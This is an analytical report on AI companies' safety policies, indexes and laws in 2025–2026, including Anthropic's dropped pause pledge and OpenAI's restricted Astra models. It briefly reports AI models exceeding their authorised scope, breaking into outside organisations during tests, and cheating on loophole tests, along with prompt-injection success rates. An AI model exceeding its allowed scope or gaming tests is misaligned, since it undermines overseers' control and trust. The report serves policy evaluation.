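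Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This is a fair objection to any indicator that assumes a company can watch its users, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the safety policy it promised at a government summit in Seoul in 2024. Mistral, DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, and they took the bottom four places. Not answering may have lowered their grades, or companies that do little about safety may be less willing to answer questions about it.

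Companies' scores depend heavily on the standard used. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence earlier scored companies against 42 policies from a British government paper, and the best company reached 82%. SaferAI's scores are lower because its standard is more demanding, not because practice has collapsed since then. It compares AI companies with much older industries and calls its standard aspirational. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, which is a reason to read that score with some care.

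A company's written policy can also be a poor guide to what it does. xAI promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. A draft of its policy set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in tests of its hacking ability. The final version, published that August, left them out.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and has since been revised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will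 lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen".

The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, that it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. The pledge also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

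Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and an annual outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. It moved a stricter security standard, intended to stop states from stealing its model weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also added a roadmap, which sets out non-binding safety goals, and Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months. In these reports, Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it decided to continue.

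By dropping the pledge, Anthropic departed from the advice of both GovAI and the Berkeley centre. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to decide how much risk is acceptable before they have a finished model to sell, and Barrett and colleagues want developers to check their limits at every go/no-go decision. Anthropic still has capability thresholds, but it no longer pledges to stop if a model crosses one and it can't make the model safe.

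In other respects the new policy is closer to recommended practice than the old one. The Risk Reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, and include estimates of both the total risk and the risk that Anthropic's models add. If the company relies partly on the estimate of added risk to justify going ahead, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, mainly because they think it better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise that nobody will honour. This is a reasonable defence of changing the text, but they also accept that a company that released a model in breach of a pledge would attract far more attention than one that reported that the risk was too high and released the model anyway. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides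 what to redact.

Anthropic had said that wider outside review was not yet feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. That argument soon became outdated, as METR's staff were working in Anthropic's offices by October.

The index's reviewers want Anthropic to restore the pledge. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Williams and Freund had feared that others would use Anthropic's change as an excuse, although the index does not establish who influenced whom. If every company ties its safeguards to its rivals', all the safeguards can weaken without any company choosing that. Anthropic has tried to make this link strengthen safeguards too, by promising a serious effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is more effective and costs about the same.

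### OpenAI restricts one model and shelves another

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers.

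This is close to what the frameworks recommend. A capability threshold triggered extra safeguards, and different people got different levels of access, much as Özcan and colleagues propose. Partnership on AI also advises restricted access for the most capable models. The weak point is who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the policy that SaferAI scored, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. SaferAI gave OpenAI one of its highest marks for oversight because the board can reverse the leaders' decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override the group.

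Limits on who can use a model's hacking functions also do little if the model exceeds its instructions on its own. GPT-6.1 Astra had this problem in internal tests, where it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI's choice to shelve it is the clearest recent example of the no-go decision that the Berkeley profile recommends. The company changed a commercial plan because of an unwelcome test result, even though it had already weakened its general promise to pause. But OpenAI was free to decide otherwise, so the case is limited evidence of what it would do under greater commercial pressure.

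The delay was fairly short. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. In *AI #197*, he describes the model as more intelligent but less useful in several ways. Neither judgement shows whether OpenAI fixed the fault that stopped the model's predecessor.

### What has entered law

The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act binds developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements by other means.

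The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must identify the risks its model poses, analyse them with tests and risk models, and decide whether they are acceptable. It must then apply safeguards, report its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office and report serious incidents. Özcan and colleagues note that for open-weight models, which a developer can hardly monitor after release, the code puts more weight on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users.

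Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged that companies still fell short of the code on basic matters such as independent oversight and measurable thresholds. The reviewers may not have seen every relevant policy, because the code requires companies to give their policies to the AI Office. Mistral, for example, could have a policy there that no outside grader has seen.

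Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are only months old, so there is little evidence yet of how they work in practice.

In the United States, the states have acted before Congress. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy that also covers models used internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own policy, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law can encourage vague policies, because a commitment like "we may consider pausing" is hard to break. Anthropic now has a separate document for its statutory duties, so regulators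 may not enforce its more ambitious voluntary policy.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to have safety policies and report serious incidents. Illinois has passed a law on audits, which address one of the biggest gaps in companies' policies. How much an audit reveals depends on its scope. For example, the outside review in the Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a report, but not that its safeguards worked.

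The main agreement at federal level is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord addresses real weaknesses, such as outside audits, for which SaferAI had given Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scores of only 10% each.

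The US government has also intervened directly in model releases. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess the model. In June the government, citing national security, had stopped Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Mythos model, and it lifted the ban about two weeks later, according to NDTV. Such interventions give the government more immediate power over a release than any of the voluntary guides have, but it acts case by case, without a published threshold that developers could plan for.

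November's elections slightly improved the prospects for a federal AI law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Bipartisan measures, such as better protection of model weights, look more likely to pass, and whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports may pass too.

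### Documented influence and resemblance

The best-documented route into law starts with the companies' own policies, which Williams and Freund describe as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. The connection is plain in the Californian law, which requires developers to publish such a policy. Where the only evidence is similar wording in a guide and a law, it does not show that one led to the other.

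Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Markus Anderljung of GovAI were vice-chairs of working groups that drafted the EU code. Those roles gave them an opportunity to influence the code, but do not show which clauses they changed. RAND's influence on Anthropic is easier to see, because Anthropic's policy names RAND's fourth security level, though only in its recommendations for the industry. The submissions to NIST from IST, CDT and IAPS had less effect, since NIST does not appear to have finalised its guidelines.

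In other cases, policy or practice only resembles the advice. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria are similar to parts of the EU code, and both draw on the same ideas about risk management. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-6 Astra fits guidance from Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI is a member. But OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, four years before the guidance existed, so it need not have learned the practice from Partnership on AI.

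### Whether voluntary guidance suits the companies

Critics of voluntary guides say that companies which help to write or fund them will get measures they can accept. Those companies can then take credit for following the guides and argue that a law is unnecessary. Partnership on AI, for example, gets about half its revenue from companies. Neither its guidance nor the Berkeley profile gives outsiders the power to stop a model's release.

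Events in 2026 support much of this criticism. Four leading developers weakened their promises to pause and faced no penalty. The index's reviewers also found that public reassurances from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. Companies can also write policies that require little. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models of 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own policy, which did not require one. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

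Defenders reply that companies know their models best, and advice written without the companies' help might be impossible to follow. Some of the guidance, such as the advice on outside testing, also goes against the companies' commercial interests. Voluntary practice can also prepare the way for law, as the safety policies did. Critics have their own interests too. The index's panel includes the founder of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

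This evidence shows that companies abandon promises once keeping them becomes expensive, but not that company money changed a particular recommendation. Companies could just as easily abandon a guide written entirely by their critics if nobody could enforce it. Anthropic itself writes that the best way to apply its recommendations across the industry is probably for third parties to judge every developer's case for safety. Who writes a guide matters more once lawmakers borrow its text. California can enforce a company's policy even though the company writes it.

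### Evidence that any of this has reduced harm

There is some evidence that individual safeguards work. In tests, filters blocked most jailbreaks, and Anthropic's monitoring detected an espionage campaign. There is no evidence yet that whole policies, codes or guides have reduced harm. Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute counted injuries, thefts or accidents. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions that the index's grades do not certify how safely a particular model behaves.

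Newer tests show differences between models that a single grade can hide. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker with 17 benchmarks that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched in December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon best resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Attacks on an open-weight Nvidia model succeeded 94.3% of the time. But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of tests for exploiting loopholes, compared with 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. These results can help a company choose a model, but they do not measure outcomes for users.

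The two companies with the highest grades, Anthropic and OpenAI, are also the ones whose models broke into outside organisations during tests. The institute stopped collecting evidence before the attack on Hugging Face, so the grades do not account for it. The breaches do not show that the recommended practices fail, because both companies build unusually capable models and both disclosed what had happened.

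Incident reports under the new laws could eventually provide better evidence, if regulators account for how thoroughly each company looks for incidents. Suppose one company has 20 serious incidents in a year and detects 90% of them, while another has 100 and detects 10%. The first would report 18 and the second only 10, so the second would look safer despite having five times as many incidents.
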